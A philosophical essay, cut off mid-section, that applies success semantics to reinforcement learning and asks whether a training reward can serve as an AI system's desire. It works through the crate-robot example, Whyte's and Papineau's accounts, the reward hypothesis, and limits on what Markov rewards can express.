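# Training reward as desire: what fixes the content of an AI system's beliefs

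## Beliefs, desires and rewards

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what gives a belief its content, or what makes it a belief about one thing rather than another. A belief's truth condition is how the world must be for the belief to be true. A belief and a desire together cause actions, and according to success semantics, the belief's truth condition is whatever would make those actions satisfy the desire. For example, a woman who wants a cookie and believes there are cookies in the cupboard goes to the cupboard. This gets her a cookie if there are cookies there, so on this theory, that is the truth condition of her belief.

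Philosophers developed success semantics with people and animals in mind, and few of them doubt that people and animals have desires. It is much less clear what should count as an AI system's desires. An obvious candidate is the reward used in reinforcement learning, which is part of how many of today's systems are trained. The system acts and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm changes the system in ways that tend to bring more reward later. If the reward is what the system wants, we can immediately use success semantics to work out what its beliefs are about. If it isn't, something else must serve as the desire, or the theory gives no definite content to any of the system's beliefs.

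### The chicken and the caterpillars

The theory grew out of a remark in Frank Ramsey's 1927 essay "Facts and Propositions", collected in the posthumous *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931). A chicken has had unpleasant experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar and now avoids eating them. Ramsey allowed that one can say the chicken believes such caterpillars to be poisonous, and mean only that it abstains from eating them because of those experiences. To connect the abstaining to poison in particular, he suggested that the chicken's actions are useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous. If they are harmless, the chicken has missed a meal. He generalised that "any set of actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" might count as a belief that p, which would be true if the actions were useful.

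Ramsey took this no further. He wanted to write about beliefs that people put into words, and at the end of the essay he described his pragmatism as "very vague and undeveloped". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he thought the word "belief" was ambiguous: in an animal without language a belief is a disposition to act, while in a speaker it is a mental state that involves words. Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012) credits J. T. Whyte with extending the remark about chickens into a general theory of belief in the 1990s. Nanay thinks this was a mistake. He would apply the idea only to the simple states that guide an action directly, such as the state that sets the direction and grip of a hand reaching for an apple.

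Whether an action is useful, in Ramsey's sense, depends on what the agent wants. Abstaining from poisonous caterpillars is useful to a chicken that wants to stay healthy. Suppose a second chicken wants only to keep bitter things out of its mouth, and the poisonous caterpillars happen to be bitter. It behaves just like the first, but abstaining gets it what it wants if the caterpillar is bitter, whether or not it is poisonous, so the belief behind its behaviour is that the caterpillar is bitter. Both chickens would refuse a bitter but harmless caterpillar, the first because of a false belief and the second because of a true one. A third chicken that behaved the same way but wanted to be ill would be acting on the belief that the caterpillar is harmless.

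Suppose a belief B and a desire D together cause an action A, and A satisfies D if and only if some condition C holds. C is then the truth condition of B. An observer who sees A must also know D to work out C, because each choice of D gives a different C. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) includes desires in its definition of a belief's content, which is what guarantees the success of the actions that the belief would cause in combination with "the relevant desires". Its puzzle about partial belief also depends on a desire. Ida half believes something and can take a free bet that pays her $500 if it is false, and the puzzle arises only if she desires money.

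Real cases are more complicated because an action usually depends on several beliefs at once. The woman on her way to the cupboard also has beliefs about where the kitchen is. Nanay reports that defenders of the theory treat this as a set of simultaneous equations. On this view, the same belief helps cause many actions, each time alongside different beliefs, and its truth condition is whatever it contributes to the success of all of them. Someone can also have only true beliefs and still fail, for example because the cupboard is locked and she never thought about the lock. Nanay therefore claims only that a correct state makes success more probable. Both replies change how success determines content, but they still define success as getting something one desires.

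### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly receives an observation and produces an action. The action changes its surroundings, and the system then receives a new observation and a reward, which is always a single number. Sutton and Barto, in the field's standard textbook, illustrate this with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. In the simplest version, the robot observes whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, if the battery is low, return to its base and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Otherwise the reward is zero. Nobody tells the robot which action would have been right. This is the main difference from supervised learning, where every example comes with the correct answer.

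What the training aims to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a can at the next step counts as 1, a can one step later as 0.9, and a can ten steps ahead as about 0.39. Because the return includes later rewards, a robot with a low battery may do best to recharge, although recharging itself earns nothing.

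The trained mapping from what the system observes to what it does is its policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. To learn is to have those numbers changed by a fixed rule. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, takes philosophers through one such rule, Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate of the return to expect from each action in each situation, and the trained system picks the action with the highest estimate. After every action the algorithm computes

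reward + γ × (best estimate in the new situation) − (old estimate for the action just taken)

and moves the old estimate in the direction of the result. Suppose the can robot puts recharging on a low battery at 2. It recharges, earns 0, and finds itself with a full battery, where its best estimate is 5. The sum is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. That is positive, so the estimate for recharging goes up. In this way credit for a reward travels back along the chain of actions that led to it, and the robot comes to recharge in good time.

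A learned estimate of the return to expect from a situation or an action is called a value function. Some methods work without one and adjust the policy directly, so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. Many combine the two, using a value function, called a critic, to guide the training of a separate policy. Engineers often discard the critic after training. In all these methods, the learning algorithm uses the reward to update the weights, and the policy need not receive the reward as an observation.

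Butlin notes that engineers sometimes train a system only until it performs well enough and then let it operate with a fixed policy. Use of the system after training is called deployment. During deployment, the weights normally no longer change and nobody computes a reward, but the system still acts because its policy is enough to determine what it does.

Language models fit the same scheme, though the source of their rewards is less obvious. A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text, then undergoes reinforcement learning. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward typically arrives once, when the answer is complete. Butlin's example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 by reinforcement learning, with human judgements of its responses as the standard. People cannot grade every answer in a long training run,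 so developers usually collect a limited number of human ratings, often choices between two answers to the same question, and train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model's output for a new answer serves as the reward. For tasks with checkable results, a program can assign the reward instead, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. Users who later put questions to the finished model do not usually give it any reward.

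Sutton and Barto recall that their project began, around 1979, with the idea of "a learning system that wants something". They liken rewards to pleasure and pain, which makes the robot resemble Ramsey's chicken with its unpleasant experiences, and they hold that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. Yet they also tell the designer that the reward is "your way of communicating to the robot what you want it to achieve", and here the designer is the one who wants something. They recognize that what is rewarded and what the designer wants can differ, warning that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and lose the game. Moreover, when they speak of the agent's objective, they are defining a learning problem. Whether a trained system actually pursues reward is an empirical question.

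### The crate robot

A small example shows the difficulty. A simulated robot stands in front of a left door and a right door, and behind one of them is a crate. The robot cannot see the crate from there, but it can see whether light shows under a door. During training, the crate is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, but its room is always the lit one. A counter adds a reward of 1 whenever the robot enters that room. The developers set this up because they want the robot to find the crate.

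After successful training, the robot has an internal state, L, which arises when light shows under the left door and makes the robot go left. A matching state makes it go right. L is about as simple as the chicken's disposition to leave caterpillars alone, so some readers may prefer a more modest word than "belief". But L guides the robot according to what is behind the doors, and we can ask under what conditions it guides the robot correctly.

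The developers then deploy the robot with its weights fixed and the counter removed. One day the crate is on the right and the light is on the left. L arises, and the robot goes left and ends up in a lit room with no crate. What was L about, and was it true that day?

Suppose the robot's desire is to find the crate. Going left satisfies this desire if the crate is on the left, so L is the belief that the crate is on the left, which is false that day. If the robot's desire is instead to be in the lit room, L is the belief that the left room is lit, which is true. We can't tell from the robot's behaviour which desire it has, because it would go left in either case. Its training record doesn't settle the question either, since the light and the crate were always together. But the difference matters to the developers, because a sensor that detects crates could help a robot that wants the crate,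 while a robot that wants the light would still walk past the crate.

Success semantics will deliver a verdict on L as soon as somebody supplies the desire. There are five candidates:

- The reward itself, so that what the robot wants is for the counter to go up. It did want this in training, if it wanted anything of the kind, but on the day of the empty room there is no counter.
- Internal value states. Training may have left in the robot a learned estimate of return that is higher for one door than for the other, and this estimate might move the robot much as a desire moves an animal.
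- The designer's intention. The developers had the crate in mind when they installed the counter, and perhaps the robot has its goal from them, as a thermostat has its purpose from whoever made it.
- The learned goal, meaning the outcome that the trained robot in fact steers towards. This could be the crate or the lit room, or something that occurred to nobody.
- A goal that someone states in words. The robot as described reads no text, but its developers could build a version that takes written instructions and tell it each morning to find the crate. Users of language models do much the same with every prompt.

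Which of them can serve as desires in success semantics depends on what the theory requires of a desire.

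## What success semantics asks of a desire

The cookie example involved one belief and one desire. Whyte's principle of 1990 covers every desire that a belief might combine with. A belief's truth condition, in the wording that Nanay quotes, is whatever guarantees "the fulfilment of any desire" by the action that the belief and that desire would together cause. If A(B, D) stands for the action that a belief B and a desire D would cause, the principle comes to this:

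A belief's truth condition is the least demanding condition that guarantees, for every desire, that the action the belief and desire together produce will satisfy that desire.

The words "least demanding" are not in Whyte's account, but something like them seems necessary. If cookies being in the cupboard guarantees success, then so does cookies being in the cupboard on a Tuesday, but the belief that there are cookies in the cupboard is not about Tuesdays.

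The quantifier "any desire" is Whyte's own, and it matters because each further desire rules out some of the contents a belief might have. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, gives the example of someone who believes that the store near his home is a bakery. When he wants bread, the belief sends him to the store. When he wants to learn a bread recipe, the same belief, together with the belief that a friend of his works there, makes him call the friend. If bread were all he ever wanted, any shop that sold it would make his actions succeed, and the theory could not distinguish the belief "that is a bakery" from "that shop sells bread". The version by the philosophers Dokic and Engel is equally general, since its truth conditions guarantee success "whatever the underlying motivating desires" (quoted in González de Prado Salas 2018, *Still Unsuccessful*).

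### The circle

All this assumes that desires already have satisfaction conditions. Under Whyte's companion principle, a desire's satisfaction condition is whatever is bound to result from the actions it causes if the beliefs behind those actions are true. On this view, the woman in the kitchen wants a cookie because she ends up with one whenever she is right about where things are. But combining the two principles is circular, because the content of beliefs then depends on the content of desires, which in turn depends on the content of beliefs.

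Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his book *Philosophical Naturalism*, compares this to "trying to solve a single equation with two unknowns". In his view the two principles express one constraint, that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires they are aimed at, and a great many interpretations meet it. Making the same swap in what the beliefs and the desires refer to turns one interpretation that works into another. The two readings of the crate robot differ in this way, with the crate in one and the light in the other. Less charitable pairs of belief and desire also fit. For example, the robot might want to get away from the crate and believe that the crate is on the right.

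Dokic and Engel hold that the circle is harmless as long as there is good independent evidence for attributing either the desires or the beliefs. Shojaeenejad objects that this turns a theory of what it is to believe something into a method for finding out what someone believes. The objection seems right, and it applies to the robot. Developers who already knew that the robot wanted the crate could work out what L was about, but they would have assumed what was in question.

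A more technical reply defines beliefs and desires together by their joint role, as some philosophers define all the terms of a scientific theory at once. Shojaeenejad spells out what such a definition would contain if it drew only on the two principles: there are two kinds of state, they combine to produce behaviour, and the behaviour gives states of one kind a certain property when states of the other kind have a certain other property. This does not determine which states are the beliefs or which property is truth. One could relabel the beliefs as desires, and truth as fulfilment, and the definition would still hold.

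### Desires that end and actions that return

Whyte accepted that something else had to supply the content of at least a few desires, which he called basic desires in "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991). He started from Bertrand Russell's suggestion that a desire is for whatever makes it go away, and added reinforcement, the strengthening of a tendency to act by what the action brings about. Russell's suggestion isn't enough on its own, because a disgusting video can take away someone's hunger and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition. But losing his appetite to a video doesn't reinforce a hungry person's tendency to watch videos, whereas someone who found a restaurant open at midnight will probably go back there the next time he is hungry.

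Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, puts the idea in a precise form, which Whyte himself did not do. An outcome G is the satisfaction condition of a desire D if and only if two things hold:

- There is an action A such that D causes A, A causes G, and G brings D to an end.
- The ending of D makes it more likely that D will cause A in the future.

Someone wants chocolate, goes to the fridge and gets some. Getting chocolate ends the desire and makes them more likely to go to the fridge the next time they have it. The desire is for chocolate because getting chocolate has these two effects. This definition doesn't mention belief, so it breaks the circle.

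Some desires seem to continue after they are satisfied. A person may drink a cup of tea and want another. Whyte's answer is that the first desire has ended and a new one has replaced it. Papineau raises salted peanuts, which seem to feed the desire for them, and sour grapes, where not getting something ends the desire for it. He is discussing the theory that relies on extinction alone, and Whyte's version can deal with both cases. Eating a peanut ends one desire and a new one replaces it, as with the tea. Failing to get the grapes ends the desire but does not strengthen whatever the person did to get them.

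Imitation cherries are a harder case for the definition. Suppose someone wants real cherries but can't tell them from good imitations. Eating an imitation will end her desire and send her back to the same shop, so the definition implies that she wanted cherries or imitations. Whyte tried to repair this by adding that the outcome must go on ending the desire and reinforcing the action however much the person's perception improved. With sharper senses she would notice the imitation, and eating it would no longer end her desire. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that one can't decide what counts as an improvement without knowing what the person wants. Shojaeenejad thinks the circularity is less obvious, since one might define improvement simply as the power to discriminate more finely. But he agrees that only some discriminations are relevant to a desire for cherries, and that the desire itself seems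 to determine which. He would start instead with desires for one's own sensations, such as a cherry-like taste, which an imitation satisfies as well as a real cherry.

The lit room with no crate is the robot's equivalent of the imitation cherry. If only the reinforcement that actually took place matters, training does not settle whether the robot desires the crate or the light, because the two always appeared together. If, as Whyte's account suggests, the reinforcement that would have taken place had they appeared separately also matters, the answer depends on how the developers built the counter. A pressure plate under the crate would not have registered a visit to a lit room without the crate, but a light sensor would have. The robot's behaviour and weights could be the same in both cases.

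### Two jobs for reward

Fred Dretske also used reinforcement in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). As Ludwig (1993) reports the view in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, a pure desire for R is an organism's tendency to form a certain kind of link when a movement results in R. The link connects the movement to the internal state that indicates the circumstances in which it was made. For a rat to want food is for food to create such links in it. Dretske does not require that R end the desire, and he relies on the organism's actual history of learning, whereas Whyte relies on what would be reinforcing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Dretske as holding that desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning, and credits Timothy Schroeder with making this a complete theory of desire.

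These accounts don't support the claim that a system trained on reward wants reward. In Chandler's version of Whyte, the desire is D, a state that exists before the person goes to the fridge. Reinforcement is a change in what D is likely to cause, and the definition includes it as part of what makes D a desire for chocolate. The person need not want reinforcement or know that it occurs. For Dretske, the desire is the tendency to form links, and R is the thing desired. An animal's R is something that happens to the animal, such as food arriving in its mouth. The number on the robot's counter may never reach the robot's policy, so entering the room seems at least as good a candidate for R as the number.

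Reward could play either of two roles in success semantics, and the robot's beliefs have different contents depending on which it plays. Suppose first that reward takes the place of the desire. L is then true if and only if going left makes the counter go up. Once the developers have removed the counter, nothing the robot does makes it go up, so L is false every day, including the days when the crate is behind the left door. Suppose instead that reward gives some other state its content as a desire, so that a state in the robot is a desire to be in a certain room because of what the counter rewarded. L can then be true on some days of deployment and false on others, even without a counter, and the robot need never represent or pursue reward. This second role requires the robot to have a state for reward to give content to.

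Papineau separates the two jobs even more sharply, although he rejects the reinforcement account. He holds that a desire is satisfied by the result it has the biological purpose of producing. In his sense, something has the purpose of producing an effect if it is there because a selection process favoured things that had that effect. Evolution and individual learning are both selection processes, so a learned desire can also have a purpose. Beliefs come second in this scheme. They have no results of their own, and selection favours them "at one remove", for helping to cause actions that bring about whatever the agent desires.

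On this picture, what selection favours differs from what the agent wants. Natural selection favours passing on genes, but the creatures it has produced want warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream. Papineau suggests that our ancestors lacked the cognitive capacity to aim directly at reproductive success, and that short-term goals correlated with it well enough. People go on eating chocolate even when they know that it makes them fat and does nothing for their reproductive prospects. If reward is to a trained system roughly what reproductive success is to an animal, we have no reason to expect the system to desire reward, though it could.

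Papineau argues that creatures that deliberate do not need reinforcement. He has often bought chocolate at the corner shop, but he finds he has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. This counts against a theory on which successful means become ends. It is less clear that it counts against Whyte's theory, which requires only that someone who wants chocolate is now more likely to go to the shop. Papineau's argument is stronger for people who already know where the chocolate is, since one more success may not change their habits at all.

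### Chandler's objection

Whyte's basic desires were only the beginning of his scheme. Some desires could never satisfy the definition, such as the desire to be cremated, because the person who has the desire is no longer there when the thing happens. Whyte planned to reach these through beliefs. Basic desires would give content to the beliefs that work with them, and those beliefs would in turn give content to the other desires that they work with. Chandler thinks that this can't be done, for reasons that one can set out as follows:

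1. At the start, only the satisfaction conditions of the basic desires are known. Take one of these, D, and a belief B that combines with it to cause actions.
2. The principle for beliefs covers any desire. To apply it to B, one needs the satisfaction conditions of all the desires with which B could combine.
3. Either B combines with further desires to cause actions, or it does not.
4. If it does not, D is enough to give the truth condition of B. But then no further desire is connected to B, so there is nothing for B to help interpret.
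5. If it does, the satisfaction conditions of those further desires are still unknown, and the principle can't yet be applied to B.
6. Either way, the desires that are not basic never get any content.

The argument still works if B combines with several basic desires at once, because their satisfaction conditions are all known and so B gets its truth condition. But once B also combines with the desire to be cremated, the principle needs that desire too.

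The argument depends on its second premise, and so on Whyte's word "any". One response is to weaken that quantifier. Shojaeenejad builds up content in levels, with the simplest desires fixing the content of a first level of beliefs, those beliefs fixing a second level of desires, and so on. The drawback is that a belief interpreted using only a few simple desires may be assigned a cruder content than it really has, as happened with the belief about the bakery when the believer wanted only bread. Another response is to give up Whyte's order and solve for all the contents simultaneously, as Papineau already does for the many beliefs behind a single action. The contents of the basic desires would be known, and one would look for contents for all the other states that made the two principles true together. Chandler's argument shows that the contents can't be found step by step, but it leaves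 open whether there is a simultaneous solution and, if so, whether there is only one.

He also objects to the principle for desires because true beliefs may guarantee much more than the agent cares about. If walking to the bakery is sure to wear down one's shoes, the principle seems to make worn shoes part of what the walker wanted.

### A single desire that never changes

As described, the robot only ever goes for one thing. If that thing is the crate, and something other than L determines that it is, the circle does not arise. Chandler's objection does not apply either, because L combines with no other desires, so none are left to interpret.

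The problem is that L then has very little content. It makes the robot go left, and its truth condition is the least demanding condition under which going left takes the robot to the crate. This condition is weaker than the crate's being behind the left door, because going left can succeed in other ways. If the passages beyond the doors cross, so that the left door leads to the room on the right, going left succeeds when the crate is in the room on the right. If the passages don't cross, going left still succeeds when the crate starts on the right and somebody carries it to the left while the robot is on its way. The condition has to cover all such cases, and the only thing they have in common is that going left gets the robot to the crate.

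This changes if the robot also sometimes wants to ring a bell on the side where the crate is, so that a porter can collect it. When it has this desire, L makes it ring the left-hand bell. Crossed passages don't help it ring the correct bell, so the crate must be on the left for L to serve both desires.

The thermostat in Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* is like the first version of the robot. It "wants" the room to be warmer and "thinks" only that closing the switch will make it warmer. Bennett keeps both verbs in quotation marks. Even this simple content depends on the desire, since L could be the belief that going left leads to the crate or the belief that it leads to the light.

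A system with a single goal can have beliefs about other things. Suppose a chess program wants only to win, and has a state that arises when the opponent's queen is undefended. That state would lead to a capture in one position and a preparatory move in another, depending on what else the program had registered. Its contribution to all those moves could give it a content about the queen, in the same way that the contents of several beliefs behind one action can be separated by looking at many actions. But the program could never distinguish between two conditions that always had the same bearing on winning. The robot's L has no other states to combine with, so it cannot get a content even in this limited way.

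### Four requirements

Anything that is to serve as a desire in success semantics, whether it comes from evolution, a counter or a line of text, has to meet four requirements:

1. It has a satisfaction condition.
2. Something other than the beliefs it is to interpret fixes that condition.
3. It is at work in the agent when the agent acts.
4. It can vary while the belief stays the same.

Whyte's principle defines truth by way of satisfaction, so a desire D needs a satisfaction condition. If nothing counts as D's being satisfied, no condition can guarantee that it is. A state can influence behaviour without meeting this requirement. Bennett discusses Ned Block's example of a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another. Block called the second state a low-level analogue of a desire for a nickel, but Bennett sees nothing in favour of the comparison. The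 machine does nothing to get a nickel, and there seems to be no outcome that would count as satisfying the state. Carolyn Morillo, a theorist of desire, might resist the requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she identifies desires with episodes of pleasure, and episodes of pleasure with releases of dopamine. A release of dopamine either occurs or doesn't, and it is not obvious how the world could satisfy one.

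The circle shows that a desire can't get its content solely from the beliefs it is supposed to interpret. Suppose a developer argued that the robot must want the crate, since it plainly believes that the crate is on the left. This would prove nothing, because the belief has that content only if the desire is for the crate. A desire can still depend on other beliefs, as someone's desire to be cremated may well get its content through beliefs about funerals and wills. Dokic and Engel would reject even this limited requirement, as would anyone who thinks that a joint definition of belief and desire is enough.

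Papineau's example of Cuthbert Coward shows why the desire that fixes a belief's content must be one that moves the agent. Cuthbert would far rather stay unhurt than win a battle. Natural selection may have disposed him to believe beforehand that he will come through unhurt, even when he won't, because soldiers who believe this do not flinch and so share in the spoils. If the truth condition of his belief were whatever made his actions spread his genes, the belief could be true while he was being wounded. But Cuthbert wants to stay unhurt, and going into battle satisfies that desire only if he does stay unhurt. This is therefore the truth condition of his belief, which is false if he is wounded. Natural selection explains why he has the belief, but spreading his genes is not among the things that move him.

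At any given moment, many desires play no part in action, and some, such as a wish never to have been born, never could. On Schroeder's learning-based theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, so even a creature unable to move could have desires. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) also treats desire as a state of the reward system, though a different one. Success semantics can accept that such desires exist, but a desire that plays no part in causing an action cannot help determine what the belief behind that action is about.

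Variation is the most doubtful of the four requirements. The argument for it is that of the robot and its bell, and Papineau gives a biological version. An animal's desires change because different results suit it at different times, and its beliefs change so that it can find the means to whatever it currently wants. Ludwig makes a similar point against Dretske. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back, hit you or plot your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want, so no single kind of behaviour goes with the belief.

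But Papineau himself imagines a counterexample, in which beings have the sole aim of maximizing their genetic legacy and choose every action by working out what will best achieve it. They would have one desire for life and, presumably, an enormous number of beliefs about food, rivals and the weather. The theory can interpret those beliefs for the same reason that it can interpret the chess program's. The simple action-based theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, also gives no reason why a desire must be able to change. A system that fails this requirement can still have beliefs, but they will be only as fine-grained as its other states and its one goal allow. In the robot's case, that means L has no content about where the crate is.

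## Whether a reward is something that can be satisfied

The robot's counter seems to supply the satisfaction condition that success semantics requires. It adds 1 when the robot enters the right room and 0 when it enters the wrong one, so we could read 1 as "satisfied" and 0 as "not satisfied". We could read rewards in games the same way. In an example from *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), an agent receives 1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 for a draw. If it wants to win, it gets what it wants exactly when the reward is 1.

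But training aims at the highest return, and a return can take any value. Because of the discount, a crate adds more to the robot's return the sooner the robot reaches it, but there is no cutoff after which the crate comes too late to count. Likewise, no number of cans is enough for the robot that collects them, because one more is always better.

If we stipulated that ten cans satisfy the robot's desire, that threshold would reflect our choice and nothing about the robot, because the training algorithm treats the step from nine cans to ten just like the step from ten to eleven. If instead only the highest possible return satisfied the desire, one missed can in the morning would make it impossible to satisfy for the rest of the day, however well the robot did afterwards. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent can have maximum reward as its goal without ever attaining it, as long as it keeps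 trying to increase the amount.

Animals seem to be different. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that a biological drive is more like a minimum to meet than a quantity to maximize, because variables such as body temperature have lethal limits. A thirsty animal can drink until it has had enough. An engineer could imitate this by adding 1 to a counter whenever a robot's temperature was in the safe range, so using numbers doesn't in itself rule out satisfaction. But a person or evolution has to determine what counts as enough.

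### The reward hypothesis

Perhaps the difference between satisfying a desire and maximizing a sum is superficial, because pursuing any goal means maximizing some sum. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed something like this in 2004 with his reward hypothesis, which holds that we can understand any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Wanting a cookie would then amount to having a very simple reward function.

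Even if the hypothesis is true and every goal corresponds to some reward function, some reward functions may not correspond to anything an agent could get or fail to get.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. A reward function expresses the goal if it ranks policies by expected return in the same order as the preferences do. They prove that a suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

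- Completeness. Given any two outcomes, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity. Preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity. If someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
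- Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount that depends only on that step.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that one can assign each history a number, its utility. One could then define the reward for each step as the resulting change in utility, but computing it might require a memory of everything that happened before. The fifth condition removes this need by ensuring that there is a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step.

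In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that all goals meet the five conditions. Completeness requires a person to rank a walk on the beach against breakfast on a single scale, and they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length. Independence rules out the attitudes to risk that people show in the Allais paradox, a problem about choices between gambles. They would keep reward, but recommend that researchers also consider other ways of describing goals, including logical ones. A logical goal, such as "the crate is in the yard", is true or false of a situation, so it has the satisfaction condition that a return lacks.

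Hamidi and Deacon show how a goal can violate independence with the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a budget. For illustration, suppose a forager may run an expected risk of at most 1 per day. A poor patch yields 4 units of food at a risk of 1, a rich patch yields 10 at a risk of 2, and staying at home yields nothing at no risk. The forager has to prefer the poor patch, since the rich one exceeds the limit. Now suppose the forager tosses a coin before going to either patch and stays at home on heads. The gamble on the poor patch gives an expected 2 units of food at a risk of 0.5, and the gamble on the rich patch gives 5 at a risk of 1. Both gambles are within the limit, so the forager now prefers the one on the rich patch. Mixing the same third option into both alternatives has reversed the preference.

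No reward can express this goal. The forager's best plan is to visit the rich patch on half the days, which it prefers to going every day or staying at home every day. But the expected return of a coin toss is the average of the returns on its two sides, which can't be higher than both.

When the conditions do hold, a reward function expresses only an ordering of outcomes from worse to better. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Two utility functions can assign very different numbers to the same outcome and still represent the same preferences, so a number has meaning only through the preferences that the whole function represents. Those preferences don't specify which outcomes would satisfy someone. Two people may both prefer three cookies to two and two to one, even though one of them wanted one cookie and the other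 wanted three.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, comes closest in reinforcement learning to describing a goal that an agent either achieves or doesn't. The paper describes a designer, Alice, who can influence a learning agent, Bob, only by rewarding him. In the simplest case, Alice divides Bob's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Under the looser of the paper's two definitions, a reward function expresses her task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one. The paper proves that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express, such as always moving in the same direction around a grid, whichever direction that is.

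The reason is easiest to see in a smaller case, modelled on another of their examples. A robot passes through two junctions and turns left or right at each. Alice accepts the policies that turn once each way, left-right and right-left, and rejects left-left and right-right. Let a(L) and a(R) be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and b(L) and b(R) the rewards at the second, already discounted. The four returns are:

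- left-right: a(L) + b(R)
- right-left: a(R) + b(L)
- left-left: a(L) + b(L)
- right-right: a(R) + b(R)

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a(L) + a(R) + b(L) + b(R), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher return than each unacceptable one, the first total would be higher than the second. So Alice can't express the task, whatever numbers she chooses.

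A Markov reward for the robot's second turn can't depend on its first. This problem goes away if what the robot observes at the second junction includes a record of what it did at the first, and Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel's group solves it by enlarging the state in this way. The theorem therefore limits rewards that depend only on the present step, and leaves open what rewards could express given a richer record. Tasks that Markov rewards can't express are common, though. Abel's group tested 200 random tasks at each setting of several small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found inexpressible tasks at nearly every setting.

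Even when a reward function expresses Alice's task, Alice still decides which policies are acceptable. If three policies have expected returns of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.3, the same reward function expresses both the task on which only the best policy is acceptable and the task on which the best two are.

### Beliefs about which action is best

A return allows us to compare actions, so we could try to build success semantics on the comparison and do without the line. Write Q(w, a) for the return to expect if the agent takes action a in world w and then acts as well as it can. The graded version of the theory is this:

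A state that causes action a is true in exactly those worlds where no other available action has a higher Q than a.

Whyte's principle now refers to "highest expected return" instead of "fulfilment", so no amount of reward has to count as enough. The expected return must be calculated over only the chance events in w, such as a door that sometimes sticks, and not over the agent's uncertainty about what w is like. On the day when the light is on the left and the crate is on the right, a robot that knows only its training would rightly expect a higher return from the left door. If that kind of expectation determined whether L is true, L would be true that day, and a well-trained system could never have a false belief.

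Suppose the counter adds 1 for each crate in the room the robot enters and subtracts 3 if the robot falls into a pit. L, the state that makes the robot go left, then gets the following verdicts.

| Behind the left door | Behind the right door | Return for left | Return for right | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one crate | nothing | 1 | 0 | true |
| nothing | one crate | 0 | 1 | false |
| one crate | two crates | 1 | 2 | false |
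| nothing | a pit | 0 | −3 | true |

If L were the belief that there is a crate on the left, it would be true in the third row and false in the fourth. But in every row, L is true exactly when left is the better choice, whatever is behind the doors. So L has the content "going left is best". In the previous version, where the robot simply wanted the crate, L at least meant that going left would get it to the crate. Now the crate matters only because it adds to the return, and an extra crate elsewhere can make L false.

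Any other state that makes the robot go left has the same content as L, whether light, smell or noise produces it. If each room holds one crate, L and the state that makes the robot go right are both true, though they would normally seem to contradict each other.

The graded version is also very demanding. A chess program trained with a discount gets a higher return from a quick win than from a slow one. If it mates in five moves when it could have mated in three, the state that caused its first move is false, even though the program won. One could count any action close enough to the best as successful, but the choice of how close would again be arbitrary.

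The graded version works better for a system with many states that combine, such as the chess program with its state for an undefended queen. We can look for a single condition that this state contributes to what makes each resulting move best, and that condition could still be a fact about the queen. The robot's L always leads to the same action, so we can find no condition for L beyond the one that makes that action best.

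### Different rewards, same behaviour

The graded version suits rewards well in one respect. It depends on which action is best, and many changes to the rewards don't affect which action is best.

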